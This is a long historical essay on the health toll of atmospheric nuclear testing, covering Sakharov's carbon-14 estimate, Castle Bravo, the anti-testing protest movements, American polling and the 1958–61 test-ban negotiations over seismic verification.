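Teller also promised that fallout would soon stop being a problem. He told President Eisenhower that with more testing, the laboratories could build "virtually clean" weapons that got almost all their energy from fusion and left hardly any fission fragments. This argument made public fear of fallout a reason for more tests, and according to von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, it turned Eisenhower against a test ban.

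### Pauling, Commoner and Sakharov

The critics started from the same small individual risks and multiplied them by whole populations. Pauling, who had won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and organised a scientists' petition against testing, concentrated on carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that forms when neutrons from an explosion strike nitrogen in the air. Living things take it up as they do ordinary carbon, and its half-life is about 5,700 years. In a 1958 *Science* article, he estimated that the carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would eventually cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects, as well as several hundred thousand stillbirths and deaths of embryos and newborns.

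Barry Commoner, the St. Louis biologist behind the tooth survey, was less concerned with producing a total. He held that scientists could estimate how many people a test would harm, but had no special authority to decide whether the military gain was worth that harm. He saw this as a moral and political choice for citizens, who needed the facts to make it. On this view, the Commission overstepped even where its figures were right, because it presented a judgement about acceptable risk as a scientific finding.

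The most detailed calculation came from inside the Soviet weapons programme. In June 1958 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published an estimate of its long-term harm in the Soviet journal *Atomic Energy*. A colleague, O. I. Leipunskii, had already pointed out that a "clean" bomb would still produce carbon-14, and Sakharov (1958) calculated how much in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*. Fusion and fission release nearly the same number of neutrons per megaton, so removing the uranium would barely reduce the carbon-14.

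He found that the carbon-14 from one megaton would deliver 0.00075 roentgen (an older unit, here about a hundredth of a sievert) to a person's tissue, added up over all the generations until it decays. He then made three assumptions:

- The world's population over the next several thousand years would average 30 billion, about ten times the population of his day.
- Each roentgen to the reproductive organs would cause hereditary disease in one case out of 10,000, with no threshold. He derived this from experiments on mice and from the share of human disease that he attributed to natural radiation.
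- Cancer, weakened immunity, premature ageing and other effects would bring the total to three times the hereditary cases alone.

The arithmetic is short:

30 billion × 0.00075 × 0.0001 ≈ 2,200 hereditary cases, and 2,200 × 3 = 6,600 victims per megaton

Sakharov's 6,600 victims per megaton include people with hereditary diseases as well as people who die. He spread them over about 8,000 years, which is less than one person a year for each megaton in a world of 30 billion people. Including strontium-90 and radioactive caesium raised his estimate to about 10,000, with the additional cases occurring within two generations. By his numbers, a perfectly clean bomb would have prevented only a third of the harm, although it would have eliminated nearly all the strontium that laboratories were finding in milk and teeth.

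Sakharov estimated that the 50 megatons he believed governments had already tested would produce 500,000 victims. He also answered the usual comparisons with other risks. He wrote that cosmic rays do give people larger doses than fallout, but that the tests add to the victims of natural radiation, including people in neutral countries and in future generations. Cars kill people too, he argued, but they raise living standards, and a careless driver is legally responsible. With fallout "the crime cannot be punished", because nobody can prove that radiation caused any specific death. Teller saw the lack of provable victims as a reason to doubt the harm, while Sakharov thought it made the harm morally worse.

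Sakharov's conclusions suited Moscow, which had announced a halt to its own tests less than three months earlier. His sums were therefore worth checking, and they have held up fairly well. Von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, scaled them up to the 440 megatons that all countries eventually exploded in the atmosphere and got about 3 million victims. When he instead used United Nations dose estimates and cancer risks published by the US National Academies in 2006, he got 1.3 to 5.2 million. The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov assumed three times as many future people as the United Nations does but put the risk of cancer per sievert well below the modern value. He also expected a third of the harm to be hereditary, and researchers have found no such effect among the children of Japanese atomic bomb survivors.

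The paper had little influence at first. The US government was translating the journal, but the Western public took no notice of an unknown author. When Sakharov later objected to Soviet tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people.

### How the Commission lost its hold on expert advice

The Atomic Energy Commission had far better data than its critics, but its reassurances were hard to trust because it also built the bombs and wanted to keep testing them. The mismatch between its public statements and its own research made this worse. Burr and Montford note that its internal studies, like the 1954 findings on New York's milk, raised questions about contaminated food while it publicly attacked people who did the same. The government also treated Pauling as a suspect. The FBI watched him closely, and the State Department refused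 him a passport for a time.

Secrecy could not protect the Commission's position for long, because its critics needed little secret information. Anyone who knew roughly how many megatons the nuclear powers had exploded could use textbook physics to estimate how much carbon-14 the tests had produced. Libby himself published a paper on strontium fallout in a scientific journal in 1956. A chemist or biologist outside the weapons programme could take such figures, multiply them by the world's population and publish the result.

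Scientists in Britain added a second source of advice that the Commission did not control. The Medical Research Council reported to Parliament on the hazards of radiation in June 1956. In April 1957 the Atomic Scientists' Association, the country's main organisation of nuclear scientists, issued a statement on the danger of strontium. Laucht (2015), in *Scientists, the Public, the State, and the Debate*, describes the association's relationship with the government as ambivalent. Several of its members had worked for the state, and it tried to remain objective and unpolitical while taking part in a political argument. It wrote to the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Health and the prime minister's office two days before *The Times* reported its statement. The association's closeness to the government made it hard for officials to dismiss its scientists as agitators.

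The Commission kept its power despite this. Eisenhower wanted to halt testing but was reluctant to overrule the Commission, and he had no comparable group of experts who answered to him until he strengthened the President's Science Advisory Committee. By then the Commission could no longer speak for science as a whole. Its defenders were right that distant fallout gave each person a small dose, but they wrongly treated harm that nobody could prove as nonexistent.

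### Estimates since the treaty

In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention completed a draft study that Congress had requested. They calculated that fallout from American and foreign tests might cause about 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Simon, Bouville and Land attribute these deaths to external radiation from fallout on the ground, which they expect to cause 22,000 extra cancers, half of them fatal. The same population would have about 60 million cancers without the fallout. A National Academies summary instead attributes most of the 11,000 deaths to thyroid cancer, but this is probably a mistake, since thyroid cancer kills fewer than one patient in ten.

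The estimate is rough. Instruments had recorded fallout at fewer than 100 places in the country, and the agencies assumed that their dose estimates could be wrong by a factor of three but didn't explain why they chose that factor. The National Research Council judged the work competent but expressed the effect as an increase in the lifetime risk of dying of cancer, from 20 per cent to about 20.03 per cent (range 20.01 to 20.09). This does not fit well with the agencies' estimate, because an increase of 0.03 percentage points among 150 million people would mean 45,000 deaths. The Council may have been thinking of a more heavily exposed group, such as children born in 1951, whom the agencies analysed separately.

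The Council also objected that the agencies had given the total number of deaths with little context, when people mainly want to know their own risk. Forty years after the treaty, experts were still choosing between describing the danger as a risk to each person, as Teller had, and as a total number of deaths, as Pauling had.

Other estimates are higher, largely because they include more sources of exposure. IEER, an independent American research institute, used much of the same federal data but added an allowance for other radioactive substances inside the body, such as tritium and caesium-137. It estimated about 17,000 deaths and 80,000 cases of cancer in the United States.

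The newest worldwide estimate comes from Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons. In November 2025 it published *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025), a study funded by the Norwegian government. The accompanying announcement, *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, gives an estimate of two million or more eventual cancer deaths from atmospheric testing, and a similar number from heart attacks and strokes. The cancer figure is plausible if the linear model is correct. The collective dose to the world is about 30 million person-sieverts, which is fifty times the dose from the Chernobyl reactor accident according to the figures in *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing*. At a fatal cancer risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that dose would cause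 1.5 million deaths. The evidence that low doses cause heart disease is weaker.

Most of the people counted in these worldwide totals have not been born. Carbon-14 accounts for 26 million of the 30 million person-sieverts, and the United Nations expects people to receive 90 per cent of that carbon-14 dose after 2050. A cure for cancer would greatly reduce the toll, and a larger population would increase it. These totals are therefore poor evidence of how many people fallout had killed by any given year.

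### Heavy doses near the test sites

The dispute over small doses does not apply to people who were close to the explosions. After the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the people of Rongelap Atoll in the Marshall Islands received about 2 grays of external radiation before the Americans evacuated them. For this kind of radiation, a gray is equivalent to a sievert, so their dose was about 2,000 times the one in the worked example. A one-year-old there may have received more than 100 grays to the thyroid. The crew of the Japanese fishing boat received between 1.7 and 6 grays, enough to make people ill within days or weeks.

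The thyroid absorbs iodine, and the people of Rongelap swallowed several short-lived radioactive forms of it with their food. In the United States the most important form was iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days. Debris that spends a year in the stratosphere loses almost all of its iodine-131, but debris from the Nevada tests could reach American pastures and milk within days. Simon and his colleagues estimate that a girl born in 1951 in St. George, Utah, received a thyroid dose of about 0.3 grays if she drank ordinary milk and about 2 grays if she drank goat's milk. A girl in Los Angeles, which was usually upwind of the test site, received 0.003 grays from ordinary milk.

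The estimates in American Scientist make it possible to calculate how likely it is that fallout caused a given case of disease:

| Group and disease | Extra cases from fallout | Cases expected anyway | Share due to fallout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands, thyroid cancer | 219 | 126 | 63% |
| United States, thyroid cancer (Nevada iodine-131) | 49,000 | 400,000 | 11% |
| United States, leukaemia deaths | 1,800 | 1.5 million | 0.1% |
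| United States, all cancers (external radiation only) | 22,000 | 60 million | 0.04% |

If a Marshall Islander had thyroid cancer, the tests had more likely than not caused it, whereas the chance that they had caused an American's non-thyroid cancer was negligible. The estimate in the second row is very uncertain, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000 extra cases, but it suggests that the American public was wrong to focus on strontium-90 in the 1950s instead of iodine. The Commission's scientists did not look closely at iodine until the 1960s, and the National Cancer Institute did not publish its county-by-county estimates until 1997.

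*Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in Populations* (2026) also found that in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons near Semipalatinsk, each additional 10 millisieverts of radiation was associated with a 0.9 per cent increase in the risk of dying of cancer. That increase is three or four times what the standard estimate implies, so other differences between the villages may explain part of it.

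### A treaty without an agreed death toll

When the three governments signed the treaty in August 1963, scientists had not agreed on how many people distant fallout would kill, or even whether it would kill anyone. They still argue about the model behind the estimates. In May 2025 a US executive order said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis" and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, to reconsider it. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the regulator kept the model in the rule it proposed in July 2026. The regulator conceded that newer biology complicates the model's straight-line relation between dose and risk, but found no accepted alternative.

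The negotiators of the 1963 treaty could leave open the question of how dangerous fallout was. In the preamble, they declared that they wanted to end the radioactive contamination of the environment, which both sides could measure, but they did not estimate how many people it had harmed.

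## How fallout turned into a protest movement

The protests grew out of a 1954 accident that made people visibly sick. Millions of people decided that nuclear tests should stop while scientists were still arguing over how many people distant fallout would kill.

Until then, nuclear tests had drawn little protest in the United States. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) reviewed more than 500 American opinion surveys, many about nuclear weapons. The public knew about the early tests, and 89 per cent had heard of the 1946 explosions at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. But the only opposition came from a small veterans' group and a few dozen Socialists. The tests of the next six years caused no public controversy.

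### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

The designers of Castle Bravo expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. When the United States detonated the bomb on a coral reef at Bikini on 1 March 1954, local time, the explosion was 15 megatons, a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the mistake to the lithium in the fusion fuel, which contributed far more energy than the designers had predicted. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, the full explanation was still secret sixty years later.

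The fireball vaporised millions of tons of coral and sand, which came down as radioactive ash. On Rongelap, about 110 miles away, the ash looked like snow and children played in it (Pierce, 2024, *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*). The islanders had already received the heavy doses described earlier when the Americans evacuated them two days later. In all, 236 Marshall Islanders had to leave their homes.

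The United States governed the islands on behalf of the United Nations, and in April the islanders' representatives petitioned the UN to stop the tests. If the tests had to continue, they wanted better precautions and compensation. American officials called these suggestions "eminently reasonable" but continued testing, and claimed there was no medical reason to expect lasting effects on the islanders' health.

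The world learned of the accident through the crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon (*Fukuryu Maru*). The 23 men had been fishing 14 miles outside the zone the US Navy had closed to shipping, and nobody had warned them of a test. They were sick by the time they reached port on 14 March. The Atomic Energy Commission had planned to say as little as possible about its hydrogen bombs, but it could not keep the secret once hospitals were treating the crew. American specialists refused to tell the men's doctors what the ash contained. But Japan had no atomic secrecy laws, and its press soon published details of the fallout.

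The US government handled the affair badly. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, claimed the boat had been inside the closed zone. The US Embassy asked the Japanese government whether any of the fishermen had communist relatives or listened to communist radio stations, and the Foreign Ministry found no such connections. In September one of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of a liver disease that radiation may have aggravated. The United States gave his widow the equivalent of $2,800, and in January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million for the losses its tests had caused.

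Most of that loss was in fishing. The Lucky Dragon's catch had gone to market before anyone knew it was radioactive, and inspectors found contaminated tuna on other boats. Shoppers stopped buying fish. Tamaki Uemura, president of the Japanese YWCA, wrote to President Eisenhower's wife that fish was a "must item" in the Japanese diet. The United States also enlarged the closed zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, which shut Japanese boats out of more of the Pacific. That summer a cannery on the American west coast found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo.

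In May 1954 a group of women in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, began a petition against hydrogen bombs, with support from local fish sellers. It grew into a national campaign that by August 1955 had collected more than 30 million signatures, equal to about a third of Japan's population. Memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave the petition much of its force, but there had been no protest on this scale in the nine years since those bombings. The tuna scare may not fully explain the timing, because the American occupation, which had censored accounts of the bombings, had ended only in 1952.

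Bravo made the danger of testing much easier to grasp. Kuboyama was working in waters the Americans had declared open when ash fell on his boat, and he died six months later. Unlike the strontium-90 in milk, the ash came from a single known bomb. Contaminated tuna then brought the danger to people thousands of miles from Bikini.

On 2 April 1954, a month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" under which the nuclear powers would suspend their tests while they negotiated disarmament. They would keep their existing weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff still rejected a moratorium later that month, arguing that the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up. Nehru's idea lasted despite their objection because it gave people alarmed by fallout a simple demand to make.

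### From alarm to organisation

Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, took the issue into American politics in 1956. In April he proposed to a meeting of newspaper editors that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. Graham finds that Stevenson either called for the country to stop on its own or failed to make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. At least one polling organisation understood him differently, describing his offer in a question that October as one to stop "assuming Russia and England will do the same".

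Eisenhower used the ambiguity to attack the plan as one-sided, and he insisted on strict verification. The Soviet government made things harder for Stevenson by pressing its own proposal for an immediate halt during the campaign. In the last weeks, Soviet troops invaded Hungary while Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Eisenhower won 41 of the 48 states. Most political reporters thought the test ban had hurt Stevenson, but it cannot have decided the election, since only 17 per cent of people in a Minnesota poll considered it a major election issue. The proposal did make testing a partisan issue for a while. Graham finds a sharp split between Republicans and Democrats during the campaign and for six months afterwards, but little sign of one in the other years before the treaty.

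The next appeals came from people who were not running for office. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, a theologian and doctor who ran a hospital in what is now Gabon, issued a "Declaration of Conscience" through Radio Oslo. He warned that radioactive material would build up in people's bodies and harm their descendants, and asked the public to demand an agreement to end the tests. Schweitzer had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and stations in dozens of countries carried his message. He made three more broadcasts a year later. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who would later carry messages between Washington and Moscow, had travelled to the hospital to persuade him to speak.

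Scientists organised at the same time. Linus Pauling began a petition among American colleagues in May 1957, with help from Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, and then extended it abroad. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries who wanted an international agreement to stop testing. Some accounts wrongly list Albert Einstein, who died in April 1955, among the signers, perhaps because he signed a manifesto against nuclear war with the philosopher Bertrand Russell shortly before his death. Pauling's petition made it harder for the Commission to present its critics as a few eccentrics, though it did not settle the scientific dispute and many of the signers had no special knowledge of radiation.

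The largest American group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). Veteran peace activists conceived it in 1957 and recruited Cousins and the Quaker Clarence Pickett to lead it. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes SANE as a publicity and lobbying organisation with a long list of celebrity sponsors. SANE introduced itself in November 1957 with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*, and readers responded by forming local chapters, which SANE's founders had not planned. In May 1960 thousands filled Madison Square Garden to hear speakers ranging from the former Republican presidential candidate Alfred Landon to the socialist Norman Thomas. About 5,000 of them then marched with Thomas to the United Nations.

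Britain tested its first hydrogen bombs in 1957, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began there in February 1958. That Easter several thousand people walked from London to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, about fifty miles away. The march became an annual event, and by the early 1960s it ended in London with crowds that organisers put at 100,000 or more. Concern about fallout helped bring people to the marches, but a test ban would not have satisfied the campaign's leaders, who wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did.

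The moratorium that began in late 1958 made fallout a much less urgent issue until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. On 30 October it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest in history. Two days later, women in many American cities left their homes and jobs for a one-day "strike" against the arms race. Dagmar Wilson, a children's book illustrator in Washington, had organised it with friends in about six weeks, and the women called themselves Women Strike for Peace. The organisers said 50,000 women took part in 60 cities, a figure most popular accounts repeat. Amy Swerdlow, a member who later wrote the group's history, could account for only about 12,000. That was still an impressive turnout for a group with no staff or membership list, though far too small to call a mass uprising of American mothers.

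### Milk, children and mothers

Nuclear war would have been far worse than fallout, and Americans feared it more. Boyer reports that in 1959, 64 per cent of them named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. When Gallup asked an open question about the most important problem that year, between 1 and 3 per cent mentioned nuclear tests. Campaigners focused on fallout in milk despite this widespread fear of war, which moved few people to action.

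A citizen could do little about the threat of nuclear war, which is one reason it drew fewer people into protest than fallout from tests did. In December 1959 Eisenhower's civil defence director complained to the cabinet that *On the Beach*, a film in which fallout from a nuclear war kills the last survivors in Australia, left audiences with "a feeling of utter hopelessness". He worried that such people would not prepare for an attack, but they were also unlikely to join a campaign. Fallout from tests had an obvious remedy, since it would decline once governments stopped exploding bombs in the air. In the meantime parents could write to a senator or send a child's tooth to the St. Louis survey that measured strontium-90 in baby teeth.

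Fallout also drew attention because it was a health question. In a national survey in April 1957, interviewers asked people how interested they would be in various newspaper stories about science. Graham's figures show that 60 per cent were very interested in whether bomb tests would affect their health, only ten points below the figure for new treatments for disease and three times that for the discovery of a new star. Magazines responded to this interest. *Consumer Reports* examined the country's milk in March 1959, and that summer the *Saturday Evening Post* ran a two-part feature, "Fallout: The Silent Killer". Milk was a particularly disturbing subject because parents thought of it as especially healthy for children.

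SANE's best-known advertisement applied this approach in April 1962, shortly before the United States resumed atmospheric tests. It showed Benjamin Spock, whose book on child care was in millions of American homes, frowning down at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". Spock was a children's doctor with no expertise in radiation or Soviet policy, but parents already trusted his advice on fevers and feeding, and the advertisement presented nuclear tests as the same kind of problem.

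Women Strike for Peace made a similar claim for its members. Officials could hardly deny that the safety of her children's milk was a mother's business, even if they thought she did not understand deterrence. The group deliberately used this standing. Its members dressed respectably, brought their children, and addressed the wives of both leaders, Jacqueline Kennedy and Nina Khrushcheva, as fellow mothers.

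The appeal did not win over women in general. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites a survey in which 47 per cent of women had no opinion on the treaty or had not heard of it, compared with 22 per cent of men. About 13 per cent of both men and women opposed it. Most of the women with no opinion were probably less used to following foreign policy, and the campaigns had not changed that. Motherhood gave an active minority of women a strong reason to organise and made them difficult to attack.

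### The suspicion of communism

Critics still accused supporters of a test ban of repeating Moscow's line, because the Soviet Union said it wanted one too. Peace petitions were especially suspect. In 1950 a communist-led organisation had collected hundreds of millions of signatures for the Stockholm Appeal against atomic weapons, when the United States had far more of these weapons than the Soviet Union. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security demanded that Pauling name the people who had helped him gather signatures. He refused, saying they might suffer for it.

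SANE gave in to pressure from the same subcommittee. Just before the Madison Square Garden rally, Senator Thomas Dodd told Cousins that Henry Abrams, one of the rally's main organisers, was a communist. Abrams would not discuss his politics with Cousins, and Cousins removed him. After the rally, SANE's board declared that communists were not welcome as members and required local groups to accept the rule. Several New York chapters left rather than enforce it, and Pauling was among the prominent supporters who broke with the organisation. The leaders hoped to protect SANE's access to politicians, and they may have succeeded, but SANE lost some of its most active members just after its greatest public success.

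Women Strike for Peace learned from this. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned some of its members in December 1962, others brought babies to the hearing and handed the witnesses flowers. Wilson told the congressmen that she could not control who joined the demonstrations and did not want to. Newspapers made fun of the committee. The women also had better timing, because Americans' fear of communism had weakened by then.

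The suspicion sometimes had a basis. In Japan, communists in the movement defended the Soviet tests of 1961 as a response to American aggression, while others insisted on opposing all tests, and the movement split. American groups could avoid this by condemning both the United States and the Soviet Union. That made them more credible at home, but no American protest could put pressure on the Soviet government.

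### What Americans told the pollsters

Pollsters asked Americans different questions about a test ban, so the results are not directly comparable. A common summary nevertheless has support rising from about 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957 and 77 per cent in 1959, then collapsing in 1961. The following table gives the questions, slightly shortened, with results from Graham, Boyer and *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a list of polls from a campaign group, the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers.

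| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Should the US call off the rest of its planned hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | Should the US continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or stop them now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| April 1957 | If all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop testing, should the US agree? | 64% yes, 28% no |
| April 1958 | Should the US stop testing nuclear weapons and H-bombs? | 28% yes, 60% no |
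| November 1959 | Should the US–Russian agreement to stop testing continue next year? | 77% yes |
| March 1960 (Minnesota) | Would it be a good or a poor idea for the US to start testing again this year? | 28% good, 51% poor |
| September 1961 (Minnesota) | Russia has resumed tests and the US has followed. Do you approve of the US action? | 89% yes |
| November 1961 (Iowa) | Should the US resume testing in the atmosphere? | 55% yes, 32% no |
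| April 1962 (Iowa) | Should the US resume testing in the atmosphere? | 61% yes, 23% no |

In 1954, 1955 and 1958, Gallup asked whether the United States should stop its own tests, without mentioning the Soviet Union, and large majorities wanted the tests to continue. In 1957 and 1959 it asked whether both sides should stop, and large majorities favoured a halt. The apparent jump in support from 20 to 63 per cent therefore mainly reflects the change in Gallup's question. When Gallup again asked about American tests alone in April 1958, only 28 per cent wanted to stop them, although Moscow had just announced a halt of its own.

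In a survey of March 1955, before Schweitzer had spoken out and before SANE existed, 80 per cent of respondents wanted to continue testing and 15 per cent wanted to stop in any case. Interviewers asked the 80 per cent whether an agreement by all countries to stop would be a good idea, and 62 per cent of them, about half of the whole sample, said yes. Adding the two groups together, Graham concludes that about 65 per cent would have supported a mutual ban, virtually the same share as in 1957.

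Boyer writes that the organised campaign "unquestionably intensified public opposition to testing". Graham's evidence makes this doubtful, at least for the public as a whole, because most people had favoured a mutual halt before the campaign began. But people did learn more about fallout. In 1955 only 17 per cent could explain what it was, and by November 1961 more than half could. Newspapers and television contributed to this increase, as did the protesters.

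Boyer also observes that opposition to testing fell when relations with Moscow worsened and rose when they improved. The polls on American tests fit this pattern. In March 1960, with the moratorium holding and a summit meeting planned for May, 51 per cent of Minnesotans thought it a poor idea to start testing again. Graham finds no other survey from 1945 to 1963 with a majority against American atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union then shot down an American spy plane, and the summit collapsed. By January 1961 more Minnesotans favored resuming tests than opposed it, and by June a majority of Americans were in favor, two months before the first new Soviet test. The wording may have exaggerated the change, since both 1961 questions included a reminder that years of talks had failed to produce a treaty.

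The Soviet tests pushed opinion much further towards support for testing. Almost nine in ten Minnesotans approved when the United States resumed testing underground. Americans hesitated longer over tests in the atmosphere, which would add to the fallout. In Gallup's poll of November 1961, opponents still outnumbered supporters, but by March 1962 over 60 per cent were in favour. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported that 82 per cent, looking back, still approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Russians did. Most of those who approved said that the country had to stay ahead of Russia.

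Foreign governments reacted in much the same way. Just after the United States resumed atmospheric tests in 1962, the State Department reported in the *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* that even India and Indonesia had responded with more restraint than it had expected. One reason was that Moscow had broken the moratorium first, which let the United States present its tests as a reply. In 1954, by contrast, an American test had set off protests across Asia.

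It is less clear whether tension reduced support for a mutual ban. Between November 1959 and the summer of 1963, no national poll on Graham's list asked Americans whether both sides should agree to stop testing, so nobody knows whether, or how far, support fell during the Berlin and Cuban crises. Distrust of the Soviet Union did not by itself rule out an agreement. In April 1957, 64 per cent of Americans said they would accept a mutual halt, and three months later 80 per cent of Minnesotans doubted that the Soviet Union would keep its word.

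Only a small part of the public opposed nuclear testing mainly because of fallout. In the Iowa poll of November 1961, 36 per cent of those who opposed new atmospheric tests mentioned danger from testing, or about 12 per cent of everyone interviewed. In a Gallup poll that month, 61 per cent did not think there was enough fallout in the air to be dangerous at the time. Many people saw fallout as a threat to future generations, which was apparently not urgent enough to outweigh their fear of falling behind the Soviet Union. In July 1963, Harris found 73 per cent in favour of a test ban agreement, and 10 per cent gave reduced fallout as their reason.

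## How the rival governments reached a partial ban

Most Americans were willing to accept a halt to nuclear tests if the Soviet Union stopped too, but neither government trusted the other's word. From 1958 to 1963 the negotiators argued mainly about how each side could verify that the other had stopped. Open-air tests were easy to detect from abroad, but a small underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors.

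### The Conference of Experts

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, President Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and gave the President's Science Advisory Committee a larger role. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States would soon lead in nearly every class of weapon, so a ban would preserve its advantage. The panel thought monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could police a ban, except for small underground tests.

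Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to let scientists study the detection problem. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Burr and Montford write that the physicist Ernest Lawrence led the American delegation, but this is probably a mistake. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, name James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chairman and Lawrence as a member who fell seriously ill during the conference. Jacobson and Stein used the conference records and interviewed Fisk.

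Sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris can all reveal an explosion in the atmosphere. For a deep underground explosion that leaks no debris, only seismographs, which record vibrations in the ground, are any use. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement at every station is a push. An earthquake usually pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But a distant station may not be able to pick out that first small movement from the background noise, so a network needs many stations to identify small explosions. The Americans had data from only one deep underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

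Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. The Western scientists estimated that this network would identify 90 per cent of 20-kiloton underground explosions, but only 5 per cent of one-kiloton explosions. Two Americans calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. William Penney of Britain then presented a compromise with about 170 posts on land and several ships, and both sides accepted it on 11 August.

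The experts expected this network to detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton. For underground tests, Burr and Montford give the usual summary, that it would detect 90 per cent of explosions down to five kilotons. But the experts, as quoted by Jacobson and Stein, claimed that it could recognise as natural about 90 per cent of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That left between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that could not be distinguished from bombs without a visit to the site.

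The experts' report gave little detail on these visits and did not make clear how the international control organisation would decide that one was necessary. Finding evidence would also be hard. After the 1957 test in Nevada, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had exploded took more than two months to find radioactive material. Fisk also asked Washington whether the risk of missing small explosions was acceptable, but could not get an assurance that it was. The government had sent scientists to Geneva without making that political judgement.

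### A moratorium without inspectors

On 22 August 1958, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty negotiations if the Soviet Union did the same. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department wanted to keep testing until a treaty was in force. Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, who had just left the Commission, that its position offered only an endless arms race. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that more tests would leave the country in "moral isolation". All three nuclear powers hurried through a last round of tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

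The moratorium depended on promises, since nobody had built any of the 170 posts. In January 1959 the Americans said at the Geneva talks that the experts had been too optimistic. Data from new underground tests in Nevada suggested that the experts had underestimated both the difficulty of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes and the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical questions. Dulles had expected Moscow to see the American reversal as a breach of faith.

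Albert Latter, the physicist who had written with Edward Teller about the supposed harmlessness of fallout, raised a second problem. He showed that a state could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity, where the blast would shake the surrounding rock far less. Bethe had argued in Geneva that this would not work, but later admitted he was wrong. In July 1959 Eisenhower's new science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, warned him that muffling might make the signal 200 times weaker, so that a 100-kiloton bomb would look like a half-kiloton one. By his figures, the Soviet Union had about 1,715 seismic events of at least that size each year. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

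Both warnings were weaker than they seemed. To muffle even a ten-kiloton explosion, a state would have to dig out about a million cubic metres, a cube 100 metres on each side, without anyone noticing. The earthquake figures, which the Americans had extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936, were wrong. In 1962, better data cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40, and the number above magnitude 4 from 600 to 170. An explosion of about 20 kilotons in soft volcanic rock produces a signal of magnitude 4.75. Soviet scientists had rightly disputed the old figures, but the US Air Force kept the underlying work so secret that the correction took years, which prolonged a dispute that Americans usually blamed on Soviet secrecy.

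In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would allow underground tests below magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that a moratorium cover those smaller tests. By spring the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections were the only main issues left for the leaders to settle at a summit in Paris. The summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. But an agreement was probably not as close as it had appeared. In July the Soviet delegation finally said it would accept three inspections a year, while the Americans and British wanted 20.

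The moratorium outlasted the summit by more than a year. Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing from the beginning of 1960, but he never did. President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, also resisted pressure from the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories to resume, partly because he feared the reaction abroad. That summer, a scientific panel told him there was no urgent need to test. Meanwhile, the confrontation over Berlin was getting worse, and Khrushchev's own military wanted to test.

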